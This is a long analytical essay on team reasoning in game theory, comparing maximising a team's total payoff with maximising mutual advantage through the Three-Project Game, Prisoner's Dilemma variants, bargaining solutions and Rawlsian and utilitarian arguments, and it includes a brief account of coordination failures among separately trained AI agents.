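| Total | Mutual advantage | X and Z: 0, 0 | D and C: 5, 0 |
| Mutual advantage | Total | Z and X: 0, 0 | C and C: 2, 2 |

In the Three-Project Game, players who define the team's goal differently always get 0, even though each correctly carries out her part of her own plan. Gold and Sugden's premise that every member wants to maximise the same U is false here, because the two players want to maximise different ones.

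Each player would rather have carried out the other's plan than end up with neither. For the player who maximises the total, Z would have produced a total of 12 instead of 0. For her partner, X would have produced a mutual advantage of 40 instead of 0.

In the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, differing definitions don't cause a coordination failure, because Column should cooperate under either one. The outcome depends only on Row's definition. If she maximises the total, she defects and gets 5, as she planned. If Column seeks mutual advantage, he expects (C, C) and a payoff of 2, but gets 0. He could have guaranteed himself 1 by defecting. He would also get 0 if he maximised the total himself, but then he would have agreed to it knowingly. If Row seeks mutual advantage and Column maximises the total, he expects 0 and gets 2, so he has little to complain about, although the total is smaller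 than he wanted.

From a single play, Column can't tell whether Row was serving the team, as she understood it, or only herself. Her behaviour in other situations would help him tell. If her payoff from defecting alone were 3.5, a self-interested Row would still defect, but a Row who maximises the total would cooperate. They would also differ if they expected Column to defect. A self-interested Row would defect too, but one who maximises the total would cooperate, because (C, D) gives her 0 and him 3, for a total of 3, while (D, D) has a total of 2. So if Column punished a total-maximising Row by defecting in later rounds, she would cooperate once she came to expect it, which a self-interested player would have no immediate reason to do.

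### Which games produce which failure

Mismatched partners go wrong differently in the two games. In one, their actions don't fit together, which is a coordination failure. In the other, one player's plan succeeds at the expense of a partner who expected something else, which we can call apparent defection.

The players may fail to coordinate when the definitions select different equilibria and each player's action differs between the two. In the Three-Project Game, X and Z are both strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates from either one on her own makes herself worse off. If one player does her part of X and the other does his part of Z, each would have done better by switching to the other's plan. This is true of any two strict equilibria that differ in both players' actions.

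The loss may still fall mostly on one player. In Karpus and Radzvilas's High Maximin game, the measure selects (Down, Right), with payoffs (9, 10), while Sugden's criterion admits only (Up, Left), with payoffs (10, 1). If Player 1 follows the measure and Player 2 follows Sugden's criterion, they choose Down and Left and get (9, 0), which leaves Player 1 one unit short of her best payoff and Player 2 with nothing. Two people can therefore fail to coordinate even if both believe that teams should aim at mutual advantage.

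A player can appear to defect when the two plans give her partner the same action but give her different ones, so that only her definition affects the outcome. If she prefers the outcome of her own plan, her choice looks self-interested. Her partner's plan can't be an equilibrium in that case, because she gains by departing from it. The problem therefore arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Three-Project Game, where a player who departs from an agreed project only hurts herself.

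Chicken can produce both failures. If the drivers don't randomise, mutual advantage is greatest when both give way, but the total is greatest when one goes first and the other gives way. Suppose one driver maximises the total and decides to go first, while her partner gives way because he expects her to do the same. He gets 1 instead of 4, and she seems to have taken advantage of him. Two drivers who both maximise the total can still fail to coordinate, because the total is the same whichever of them goes first. If each decides to go first, they both get 0.

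A player who reasons by Sugden's schema acts only if she has reason to expect her partner to do his part. In the Three-Project Game, she could accept any of the projects. Suppose she learns that her partner will choose X because it has the largest total. The schema gives her no reason to join him, because he doesn't endorse the schema, but self-interest still gives her a reason. In the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, a Column who learns that Row will defect is free to defect too. The need for assurance can therefore protect him from apparent defection, but only if he learns Row's definition before he chooses.

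### Both failures in trained agents

Stastny and colleagues observed both problems in simulations. They studied what happens when different people or companies train AI agents separately and the agents later have to deal with each other. In one of their methods, a form of tit-for-tat, each agent learned to cooperate by maximising a chosen function of the two players' payoffs. It also learned to punish its partner when it detected a defection. Some agents maximised the total payoff, while others used a function that also penalised inequality.

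Agents trained separately usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In asymmetric bargaining problems, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if both agents in a pair used the same function, and much worse if they used different ones. A pair could get the top score by maximising either function, so the low scores mean that the agents fell short on both.

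In the repeated version of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the agents failed to coordinate. Neither could gain by going to a different concert from its partner. The tit-for-tat agents didn't treat the mismatch as defection and had no other way to respond to it, so they couldn't resolve the disagreement.

The other asymmetric game was a grid on which two agents collected coins. They had to move onto some coins together to collect them, which produced the largest total payoff but benefited one agent more than the other. The disadvantaged agent could also collect certain coins alone. Under a function that penalises inequality, it should sometimes do so, and its partner should not retaliate. But the tit-for-tat agents classified some of their partners' actions as defection and punished them, even though those partners were maximising a function that treated both players impartially.

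The agents knew each other's payoffs, so ignorance of them didn't cause these failures. The size of the effect may not carry over to other agents, because the games were small, the learning methods were simple, and the function that penalised inequality was not Karpus and Radzvilas's measure. But the coin game shows that agents who maximise the total aren't the only ones who can appear to defect. An agent that takes a coin for itself to even out the gains can look just as selfish to a partner that is trying to maximise the total.

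## What each definition assumes about units, lotteries and unchosen options

Karpus and Radzvilas object to adding up payoffs mainly because the result depends on the units, which are arbitrary. They show this with the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma by tripling Row's payoffs and adding 1 to Column's.

| | Original payoffs | Total | Rewritten payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | **4** | 6, 3 | 9 |
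| Only Row defects | 3, 0 | 3 | 9, 1 | **10** |
| Only Column defects | 0, 3 | 3 | 0, 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 3, 2 | 5 |

The players' preferences have not changed, but a team that maximises the total payoff would now have Row defect and Column cooperate. Mutual cooperation still has a mutual advantage of 50.

Only the tripling matters, because adding 1 to Column's payoffs raises every total by 1. A team therefore has to know how Row's unit compares with Column's to use the sum, but it doesn't have to know which of them is better off.

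Some teams know how their members' payoffs compare. Two sisters who share the housework may be confident that an hour of ironing bothers them about equally, and tripling one sister's numbers would then make the comparison wrong. The objection about units applies to teams that know only each member's preferences, such as two strangers with a payoff table.

### Rescaling and then adding

Karpus and Radzvilas avoid the problem by putting each player's payoffs on a common scale. But a team could then add the rescaled payoffs instead of looking for the smallest. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) study this rule in *Relative Utilitarianism*. It sets each person's worst payoff to 0 and her best to 1, then maximises the sum. In both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the rescaled total is 1.33 for mutual cooperation and 1 for one-sided defection, so the team cooperates whichever units we use.

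Rescaling also protects Column from exploitation in the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma that Karpus and Radzvilas use to argue against summing payoffs, where Row gets 5 from defecting alone. On the 0–1 scale, mutual cooperation gives Row 0.4 and Column 0.67, for a total of 1.07. The total is only 1 when one player defects alone, so a relative utilitarian team cooperates. However, if Row got 7 from defecting alone, the rescaled total for mutual cooperation would fall to 0.95, and the team would prefer that one player exploit the other and would be indifferent about which.

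The psychologists Misyak and Chater give a second well-known example against the sum in *Virtual bargaining* (2014). Two players have to coordinate on payoffs of either (10, 1) or (5, 5). The first pair has the larger total, but the second player would never agree to it. But if failing to coordinate gives both players 0, the rescaled totals are 1.2 for (10, 1) and 1.5 for (5, 5), so relative utilitarianism selects (5, 5), as Misyak and Chater want.

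Both examples therefore count against adding raw payoffs, but not against adding payoffs in general. The Three-Project Game is a better test because each player's payoffs already run from 0 to 10, so rescaling makes no difference. The total still favours X (10, 4) and mutual advantage still favours Z (6, 6). Someone who prefers Z needs a reason to care about the player who gets least, and the argument about units doesn't provide one.

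*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) uses an impartiality axiom that anyone adopting Karpus and Radzvilas's measure would have to reject. If two members disagree about which of two options is better, their preferences are equally strong on the 0–1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent, the axiom requires the group to be indifferent too. For example, one outcome might give two players 90 and 10 per cent of their range, while another gives them 50 per cent each. Moving from the first to the second takes 40 points from one player and gives 40 to the other, so by this axiom the two outcomes are equally good. By Karpus and Radzvilas's measure the second is far better, 50 against 10. This is an ethical disagreement about whether a gain matters more when it goes to the person with less.

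### Whether equal shares are equal gains

Karpus and Radzvilas accept that their measure involves one sort of interpersonal comparison, because it equates a unit of one player's advantage with a unit of another's. They think this is permissible because the players can work out the scale from their preferences and reference points alone, without knowing who would be happier or who has more at stake.

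The scale does have a clear meaning. In the Three-Project Game, Z gives Player 1 an advantage of 60, which means that she is indifferent between Z for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of her best payoff and a 40 per cent chance of 0. Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference in the same way, using each person's best and worst outcomes. Player 2 would also be indifferent between Z and the same gamble, and we can establish this without comparing the two players' preferences.

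Concluding that they have gained equally is a further step. Karni and Weymark call it a normative judgement and acknowledge that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. Karpus and Radzvilas's team takes this step too when it rejects X because Player 2's share of 40 is smaller than either player's share of Z. The team may not be comparing happiness, but it is treating the shares as comparable when deciding who should get what. In one respect it needs more than relative utilitarianism does, because adding shares only requires comparing the sizes of gains and losses, while finding the smallest share also requires comparing how well off the players are on the common scale.

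Karpus and Radzvilas cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who argued in 1995 that a "zero-one rule" is the only legitimate way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied. The rule assigns 1 to the top of everyone's preference ranking and 0 to the bottom. But Hausman also thought the rule was unfair. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub (1996) reports that Hausman concluded that well-being can't consist in the satisfaction of preferences, because a good account of well-being must allow ethically acceptable comparisons. Weintraub rejects Hausman's case for the rule and argues that Hausman's test would undermine other plausible accounts of the good. Hausman's argument is therefore hard to cite in support of using the rule to decide how a team should divide its gains.

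Hausman applied the rule to everything a person could imagine wanting, whereas Karpus and Radzvilas apply it to the outcomes of a single game. Ken Binmore's objection to the rule is especially strong in a single game. He imagined a jaded person who finds the best option only slightly less dull than the worst, and an eager young man for whom the difference is enormous. The rule treats these two differences as equal, which seems wrong.

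Karpus and Radzvilas reply that anyone who says this is already comparing what the two people have at stake, and that their measure is for situations in which we can't make that comparison. If we can, we should multiply each player's advantage by a factor that reflects it before we look for the smallest advantage.

This adjustment can favour the player with less at stake. Suppose that in the Three-Project Game Player 1's whole range matters three times as much as Player 2's. The adjusted advantages are (300, 40) for X, (90, 100) for Y and (180, 60) for Z. Y now has the largest minimum, so the team chooses the project that gives Player 1 the least, although she has the most at stake. A team that added the adjusted advantages would choose X. Maximising the minimum favours equal gains, and a player who gains a lot from any project easily gains more than her partner. The result may be defensible,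 but it is the opposite of what Binmore's example seems to call for.

The adjustment also doesn't help with a member who is almost indifferent. In the three-person version of Hi-Lo, a bystander who got an extra 0.01 when the others matched on Lo could move the team from Hi to Lo. Even if we scale her advantage down to almost nothing, she still gains slightly from Lo and not at all from Hi, so the minimum is still higher for Lo.

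### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi offered an argument for sums in 1955 that starts from how a group should rank lotteries. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. In the version that Karni and Weymark present, there are three main conditions:

- Each member's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
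- If every member likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the group, and if some member also strictly prefers it, so does the group.

Under these conditions, the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' payoffs,

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where each weight w is positive and c is a constant. Karni and Weymark add a technical condition, that for each member there are two lotteries between which only she is not indifferent. This makes the weights unique once we have chosen the units.

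The reasoning behind the theorem starts with the third condition, which makes the group indifferent between two lotteries that give every member the same expected payoff. The group's ranking can therefore depend only on its members' expected payoffs. The second condition requires the group to value a fifty-fifty lottery between A and B halfway between A and B. Each member's expected payoff from that lottery is also halfway between their payoffs from A and B. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected payoffs, with or without a constant, always gives halfway payoffs a halfway value.

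The choice of units doesn't affect this argument, because if we triple Row's payoffs, we can divide her weight by three and keep the same ranking. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so in the Three-Project Game a team can choose X or Y, depending on how much weight it gives each player. Karni and Weymark get equal weights on the 0–1 scale by adding their impartiality axiom, so their argument for relative utilitarianism depends on an ethical premise beyond Harsanyi's three conditions.

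Amartya Sen, and later Weymark, objected that the theorem doesn't justify utilitarianism. We could represent the same preferences by other numbers, such as the cube of each payoff, and the group's ranking would no longer be a weighted sum of those numbers. The theorem therefore supports adding up people's *welfare* only if the payoffs of expected utility theory measure welfare. This objection matters less for a team choosing between projects. A team that accepts the three conditions must rank lotteries as Harsanyi described, whatever the payoffs measure, and will never choose Z.

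### A coin that both players can see

To see why, suppose the players of the Three-Project Game toss a coin and agree that both will choose X if it lands heads and Y if it lands tails, so they always match. With a fair coin, Player 1 gets 6.5 on average and Player 2 gets 7, which are both more than the 6 each would get from Z. Both players also average more than 6 in any lottery where the probability of X is between 3/7 and 2/3.

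| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | **14** | 40 |
| Y | 3 | 10 | 13 | 30 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| X with probability 7/13, otherwise Y | 6.77 | 6.77 | 13.54 | **67.7** |

A team that maximises the total still chooses X. A team that maximises mutual advantage gives up Z and tosses a weighted coin that selects X with probability 7/13, which makes the two players' advantages equal.

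Players who randomise separately can end up on different projects, and doing so doesn't improve on Z. A shared coin always sends them to the same project. It is also stable, since a player who expects her partner to follow the coin does best to follow it too. But the players must agree beforehand on what heads means. Two strangers who can't communicate can't do this, so for them Z remains the project with the greatest mutual advantage.

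The result in the last row of the table is impossible for a team that obeys expected utility theory. The theory's independence axiom requires that if a team prefers X to Y, it must rank an option lower when some of the chance of X is replaced with a chance of Y. Karpus and Radzvilas's measure ranks X above Y, 40 to 30. Yet it gives a lottery with a 7/13 chance of X and a 6/13 chance of Y a score of 67.7, which is higher than the score for X alone. Supporters of the measure therefore have to reject the independence axiom for teams, even if they accept it for each member.

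In 1967, Peter Diamond gave a reason to reject the independence axiom for group choices. Suppose a group has one indivisible good and two members with equal claims to it, and the group doesn't mind which of them gets it. The independence axiom then requires the group to be indifferent between giving the good to one of them outright and tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives each person a chance. Many people would feel the same about conscription, where soldiers chosen by a fair draw have less to resent than soldiers chosen on an official's whim.

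Maximising mutual advantage supports Diamond's preference for the coin toss. If getting the good is worth 100 to each person and not getting it is worth 0, the smallest expected advantage is 50 when the group tosses a coin and 0 when it gives the good to either person outright. Maximising the product of the players' expected gains also favours the coin, which raises the product from 0 to 2,500. In the Three-Project Game, the product of expected payoffs is highest when X has a probability of about 0.62. Diamond's example is a good reason to doubt that a fair team must maximise a weighted sum, but it doesn't show that the team should consider only the smallest gain.

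Another difficulty arises after the coin has landed. Suppose it comes up tails, which selects Y, with a mutual advantage of 30. Z has a mutual advantage of 60, so if the team applies its measure again, it switches to Z. It would also switch after heads, because X scores only 40. Players who foresee this can't rely on the coin, and they end up with Z, which is worse for both of them on average than following the coin.

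They could reply that Player 1 has already had her chance, and that switching to Z now would take from Player 2 something he won fairly. This seems reasonable and fits how people usually think about coin tosses, but it requires the team to consider chances its members have already had, and Karpus and Radzvilas's formula contains only the payoffs still available. A team that maximises the total avoids this problem in the Three-Project Game because it prefers X to any coin toss.

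### Removing a project that nobody would choose

If there is no coin and Project Y becomes unavailable before the players choose, a team that maximises mutual advantage switches from Z to X, even though it was not going to choose Y.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual advantage, with Y available | 40 | 30 | **60** |
| Mutual advantage, without Y | **66.7** | – | 60 |
| Product of the payoffs, with Y available | **40** | 30 | 36 |
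| Product of the payoffs, without Y | **40** | – | 36 |

Without Y, Player 2's best possible payoff falls from 10 to 6. The 4 he gets from X rises from 40 to 67 per cent of his best, so X no longer seems such a bad deal for him. He gets 6 if Y is on the list and 4 if it isn't, although the team doesn't carry out Y in either case. He therefore has a reason to propose projects he would love but his partner would never accept.

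Relative utilitarianism has the same weakness. If Y and Z are the only projects, their rescaled totals are 1.5 and 1.6, so the team chooses Z. If we add a project with payoffs (10, 0), Player 1's best payoff rises from 6 to 10, and the totals become 1.3 for Y and 1.2 for Z. Adding the project switches the team's choice from Z to Y, even though the new project's total is only 1 and the team doesn't choose it.

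This kind of dependence is hard to avoid. Dhillon and Mertens quote Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out that we can't tell from preferences alone whether one person prefers *x* to *y* more strongly than another prefers *y* to *x* unless we also look at how they compare *x* and *y* with other alternatives. A team that compares strengths of preference, and knows only its members' preferences, therefore has to consult options it won't choose. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's condition that irrelevant alternatives should make no difference, mainly so that a group can take account of how strong its members' preferences are.

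A team that knew the best and worst things each player could ever want, as Hausman's version of the rule requires, could fix the scale in advance, and the loss of Y wouldn't change it. The loss wouldn't affect the ordinary sum either, because the sum takes the units as given. Karpus and Radzvilas wanted a measure that strangers could apply using only a payoff table, so their measure depends on what the table contains.

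### Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Gauthier

The product in the last table is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the payoffs the players get if they don't agree. In the table both are 0. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant multiplies every product by the same constant, so units don't matter. In effect, the rule compares proportional changes. In moving from Z to X, Player 1 multiplies her gain by 10/6 and Player 2 multiplies his by 4/6. The product of these two numbers is 1.11, which is more than 1, so X is better.

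Nash derived his bargaining solution from four requirements. The agreement should be efficient, treat the players symmetrically, and not depend on the units used to measure each player's utility. Removing options that the players weren't going to choose should not change the agreement. Treutlein (2023) reviews these requirements in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which studies how agents who can't communicate might settle on a compromise.

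In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last requirement with the rule that a player should not end up with less when new options raise the best payoff she could get and leave the others' best payoffs the same. For two players, their solution gives each the same share of the distance from her no-agreement payoff to her best payoff. If the players of the Three-Project Game can use a shared coin, the solution is the lottery that gives each of them 67.7 per cent.

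Karpus and Radzvilas's measure is close to a version of this solution for players who have only a few options and may be unable to equalise their shares exactly. So Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted the effect that looked like a defect when Y disappeared. In their view, Player 2 has a stronger claim when he could have had 10 than when he could have had only 6. Treutlein disagrees. He thinks fairness is about dividing gains equally or according to power, and that we can't judge whether gains are equal when we can't compare the players' payoffs.

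Another of Treutlein's examples shows how the rules differ. Three people have one unit of benefit to divide between two goals. Two of them share the first goal, and the third has the second. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each goal half, regardless of how many people hold it. The sum gives everything to the first goal, because each unit spent on it benefits two people. The Nash product gives the first goal two-thirds. Someone who thinks the sum is too harsh on the third person, and that the minimum takes too little account of how many people hold each goal, might find this a sensible middle position.

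The philosopher David Gauthier reached a measure very like Karpus and Radzvilas's from moral theory. In 1986 he proposed that people should choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. A person's relative concession is the share of her possible gain that she gives up, so it is 100 minus her advantage. Player 2 gives up 60 per cent under X, Player 1 gives up 70 per cent under Y, and each gives up 40 per cent under Z. Minimising the largest concession is the same as maximising the smallest advantage if both are measured from the same reference points.

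Gauthier's formulation suggests an argument for the minimum, which the appeal to units did not provide. If a team chooses X, Player 2 can complain that he has given up more than anyone would have had to give up under Z. The strength of this complaint depends on whether giving up 60 per cent of one's range is a comparable loss for different people, which is again a question about the zero-one rule.

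In his 2013 version, Gauthier again maximised the smallest gain. Karpus and Radzvilas note that he measured gains from thresholds below which people would not cooperate, but didn't specify the thresholds. According to Gold, Gauthier wanted to show that rational cooperation requires an efficient and fair outcome, but admitted he had not yet connected this social morality with individual rational choice.

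### Virtual bargaining and the problem of a baseline

Misyak and Chater apply Nash's product to people who can only imagine what they would agree to. In their theory of virtual bargaining, which Radzvilas calls hypothetical bargaining, the players first set aside any agreement that one of them could exploit by departing from it in a way that benefits herself and harms the other. From the remaining agreements, they choose the one with the largest product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement.

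The first step allows more than Nash equilibria, as Misyak and Chater show with their Boobytrap game. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 30 and mutual defection gives each 20. Each player can also give up 1 to cooperate with a boobytrap, which leaves a defector with −100. If both set boobytraps, they get 29 each. This isn't an equilibrium, because either player could save 1 by cooperating without the boobytrap, but doing so would not hurt the other player. It is therefore a feasible agreement, and a better one than mutual defection. Among 18 students who played repeatedly with changing partners, defection fell from 92.5 per cent in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma to 8.9 per cent when both players could use boobytraps. This supports the idea that people look for agreements that are safe from exploitation. But these agreements give both players equal payoffs,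 so the sum, the product and the minimum all rank them the same way, and the experiment doesn't show how people divide unequal gains.

Misyak and Chater present their theory of virtual bargaining as a link between individual and team preferences, since a team's preferences are whatever its members would agree on. Gold and Colman object that an agreement nobody has made gives players no reason to act, quoting Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". The objection is serious if virtual bargaining is meant to explain why players should do their parts. It matters less if the players already reason as a team and use the hypothetical agreement only to settle on a goal.

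Real agreements reflect bargaining power, which is more troubling for that purpose. *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, a later statement of the theory, gives the example of a gangster and his sidekick choosing seats at a restaurant table. The gangster takes the best seat and the sidekick the worst, because both know how a negotiation would end. If a team copied the results of such negotiations, some members would accept its goal only because they are weak.

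The product also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change which option has the largest product. Radzvilas (2016), in *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games*, points out that Misyak and Chater's model relies on a unique non-agreement point, which games with several equilibria don't provide. In the Three-Project Game, X has the largest product if failing to agree means getting 0. But the players might instead expect to fall back on the equilibrium in which both choose at random among all three projects, which gives them about 1.67 and 1.94 on average. They could also guarantee themselves these amounts by randomising. If we measure gains from these amounts, the product is 17.2 for X, 10.8 for Y and 17.6 for Z, so the team should choose Z.

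With this baseline, the Nash product is also no longer independent of unchosen options. If Y becomes unavailable, the corresponding equilibrium gives the players 3.75 and 2.4. The product is then 10 for X and 8.1 for Z, so the team switches from Z to X, just as it does under Karpus and Radzvilas's measure. The solution ignores unchosen options only if they don't affect what would happen without an agreement.

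The choice of baseline matters just as much to people who want every member to gain. Treutlein uses the following game to argue against normalising payoffs and adding them.

| | Player 2 chooses Left | Player 2 chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Up | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| Player 1 chooses Down | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

Self-interested players would choose Up and Left, since each does better that way whatever the other does. The total is highest at (Down, Left), even if we rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, or divide them by a measure of their spread, as Treutlein does. At that outcome, Player 1 loses 1 and gets nothing in return. Treutlein concludes that we should choose a compromise directly, using a rule that makes everyone better off.

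But Player 1 can guarantee herself only −3, because Player 2 could choose Right, though this would hurt him too. A payoff of −1 is a gain compared with −3, so (Down, Left) is the only outcome that satisfies Sugden's criterion. It also has the greatest mutual advantage, 67, if we measure from maximin payoffs. If we measure from the worst rationalizable payoff, Player 1's reference point is 0, which is already her best payoff. Karpus and Radzvilas's team then has no goal, and she can keep choosing Up. Requiring every member to gain protects her only if we measure her gain from what would have happened without the team.

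## Whether a team may ask a member to lose

Under either definition, a team may ask its members to give something up. In the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, a team that seeks mutual advantage tells Column to settle for 2 when he could get 3 by defecting. A team that maximises the total tells him to accept 0 so that Row can get 5, although he could have guaranteed himself 1. The dispute is about whether a team may leave a member with less than she could have secured on her own.

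Karpus and Radzvilas call this outcome a "complete sacrifice" of Column's interests. That description fits this game, but not every case in which the definitions differ. In the Three-Project Game, a team that maximises the total picks X, which gives the second player 4 instead of 6. He still gains from belonging to the team, because he would get nothing without an agreement.

### The separateness of persons

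The best-known objection to maximising a total comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A prudent person will accept a painful operation now to be healthy later, because she cares how well her life goes overall. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were one person. But the patient who suffers the operation also enjoys the good health, whereas Column gets nothing from Row's 5. Gold applies the objection to team reasoning, where a team that maximises the sum can sacrifice some members for others but a team that seeks mutual advantage cannot.

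Gold also applies team reasoning to a single person. Economists often model someone who gives in to temptation as a series of selves, one for each moment. Tonight's self goes out and enjoys the evening, and a later self fails the exam. Gold suggests that these selves could reason as a team over time, with tonight's self staying in to study as her part of a plan. It would be odd for tonight's self to complain, as Column can, that someone else will get the benefit, and Rawls's contrast depends on this difference.

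Utilitarians have a reply, which *Sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) quotes from the philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare argued that having equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests, as utilitarians do. A team that maximises the total counts Column's loss of 2 in full, and would spare him if Row stood to gain only 1. Robert Nozick's version of the objection is harder to answer this way. He held that using one person for another's benefit fails to respect him as a separate person, however carefully someone has weighed his loss.

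Ikeda (2010), in *ロールズの功利主義批判と「人格の区分の重視」*, reads Rawls's complaint as more about justification than distribution. On this reading, utilitarians treat people as containers for an administrator to fill with satisfaction, whereas ordinary morality entitles each person to a justification she can accept from her own point of view. The team can tell Column that the total is larger, but from his point of view that is a poor reason to take less than he could get alone. It can at least tell the second player in the Three-Project Game that he will get 4 instead of 0.

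This is a good argument for a minimum that no member should fall below, but a weaker one for Karpus and Radzvilas's rule of making the smallest gain as large as possible. A team could instead maximise the total among the joint actions that give every member at least her maximin payoff. Such a team would choose mutual cooperation in the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, like a team that seeks mutual advantage, but X in the Three-Project Game. The minimum protects Column less if the players can randomise. The team would then have him always cooperate while Row defected half the time. This raises the total from 4 to 4.5 and leaves Column with an average of 1, which is what he could guarantee himself.

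### Members who accept a loss

Some people give up a great deal for their groups. Bacharach's theory allows for those who die for a cause, but under Sugden's definition a martyr isn't taking part in a mutually beneficial practice. The mutual-advantage definition is therefore too narrow to account for everything people do for their groups.

Some apparent sacrifices fit both definitions, though. The New Statesman's *Why thinking as a team is more important than ever* (2020) gives the example of a sports team, where most members have to give up the starring role. A defender who never scores may still prefer playing in defence on a winning team to being the star of a losing one. Even a martyr's death counts as a loss only if the payoffs measure her own interests, as Sugden's do. If they represent everything she cares about, including the group's survival, she may be getting the outcome she most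 wants.

Sugden could also reply that he wanted a theory of intentional cooperation for mutual benefit, not an account of people who sacrifice themselves. He says that Bacharach perhaps had a different aim. Gold observes that theorists who favour something like the sum of payoffs tend to be doing either psychology, like Bacharach, or moral theory, like Regan. A psychologist who finds that people sacrifice themselves for their teams needs a theory that allows for it, but the finding doesn't show that the teams were entitled to ask for the sacrifice.

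A more practical argument for the sum is that if everyone must gain, one member can block a large benefit to the rest. Suppose a drainage scheme would make 99 households in a village gain 10 each and the hundredth lose 1. The scheme raises the total by 989, but it isn't mutually beneficial, because one household loses.

The obvious solution is to compensate the member who loses. If the payoffs are in money, each of the 99 households could pay 0.02, and the last one would end up 0.98 better off. Karpus and Radzvilas assume that players can't transfer payoffs, and add that if they could, the description of the game would have to include the transfers. In the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, Row could take her 5 and give Column anything between 2 and 3, and both would do better than under mutual cooperation. So the veto matters most where compensation is impossible. A veto seems reasonable if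 the member would lose something that money can't replace. But if the only obstacle is the trouble of collecting 99 small payments, it is hard to believe that the village should go without its drains.

### Tossing a coin for the roles

When nobody can pay compensation, chance may partly substitute for it. Suppose the players of the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma agree on a plan and then toss a fair coin to decide who will be Row.

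| Plan | Payoff as Row | Payoff as Column | Average | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 5 | 0 | **2.5** | **50** |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33 |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 17 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mutual advantage in the last column runs from 1, which a player can guarantee by defecting in either role, to 4, her average if she always defects and her partner always cooperates. The first plan is best for both players, and no other plan could give both of them more, because the total payoff never exceeds 5. Before the toss, then, the first plan is best under both definitions, and it is the plan that Karpus and Radzvilas called a complete sacrifice.

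The argument applies whenever every member is equally likely to end up in every role. Each member's expected payoff is then the total divided by the number of members, so maximising the total also maximises each member's expected payoff. John Harsanyi used similar reasoning for a whole society. *Original position arguments* explains that he held that people who know nothing about their position should treat every possibility as equally likely and maximise expected utility, which leads them to favour the highest average utility.

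Rawls also imagined people choosing in ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, his "veil of ignorance" hides all their personal characteristics and their conceptions of what is good. But he concluded that they would look after whoever turned out to be worst off, which in this game favours mutual cooperation, where the lowest payoff is 2 instead of 0. His caution is easier to defend when people don't know the odds and are settling the basic terms of their society than when players toss a coin they know is fair. And if the players' payoffs are those of expected utility theory, they already reflect how the players feel about risk.

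Tossing a coin for roles works only if the payoffs belong to the roles. Suppose that in the Three-Project Game the first player's payoffs go to whoever leads the project. The players could toss a coin for the leadership, and X would then give each of them 7 on average. That is better than the 6 they would get from Z, or the 6.77 they could get by using a weighted coin to choose between X and Y. But if the first player's payoffs are higher because she likes X more, a coin toss can't transfer her tastes to the second player. The players would have to imagine exchanging tastes as well as roles, and judge how much it matters to satisfy each set of tastes. That judgment is an interpersonal comparison, which the coin toss had seemed to make unnecessary.

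The players also have to keep to the plan after the coin toss. If Row defects as agreed, Column gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he has a reason to back out, which would leave both with 1. A binding contract would prevent this, and repetition can too. Suppose the players toss the coin again before every round, and if either ever breaks the agreement, both defect from then on. By cooperating, Column gives up 1 now and keeps an arrangement worth 1.5 more per round than mutual defection. This is worthwhile for him if the chance of another round is always at least 40 per cent.

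An agreement that both will always cooperate is harder to sustain. Row could gain 3 by breaking it and would lose only 1 in each later round, so the agreement holds only if the chance of another round is at least 75 per cent. If roles vary, the plan that looks more exploitative gives self-interested players less reason to cheat.

Luck still matters over a short series. After ten rounds, a player has about a 17 per cent chance of having received less than the 20 she would have got from constant cooperation. After a hundred rounds, the chance is under 2 per cent. Taking turns as Row removes the risk, since each player then gets 5 every two rounds, compared with 4 from constant cooperation.

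Two strangers who meet once have none of these protections. Column already knows his role. He hasn't tossed a coin, he won't be Row next time, and nobody will compensate him. Perhaps he would have agreed to the plan before he knew his role, but nobody asked him then. Rawls's imagined parties agree on principles and commit themselves to them, and the strangers have done neither.

A wider practice can sometimes make up for a member's loss within one pair. A driver on a side road waits for the traffic on the main road, and although she will probably never meet those drivers again, she will be on the main road herself another day. This reassures people only if their roles even out, which doesn't happen for an employee who is the junior partner in one team after another and gets the payoff of 0 each time.

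### Common interests and the collective interest

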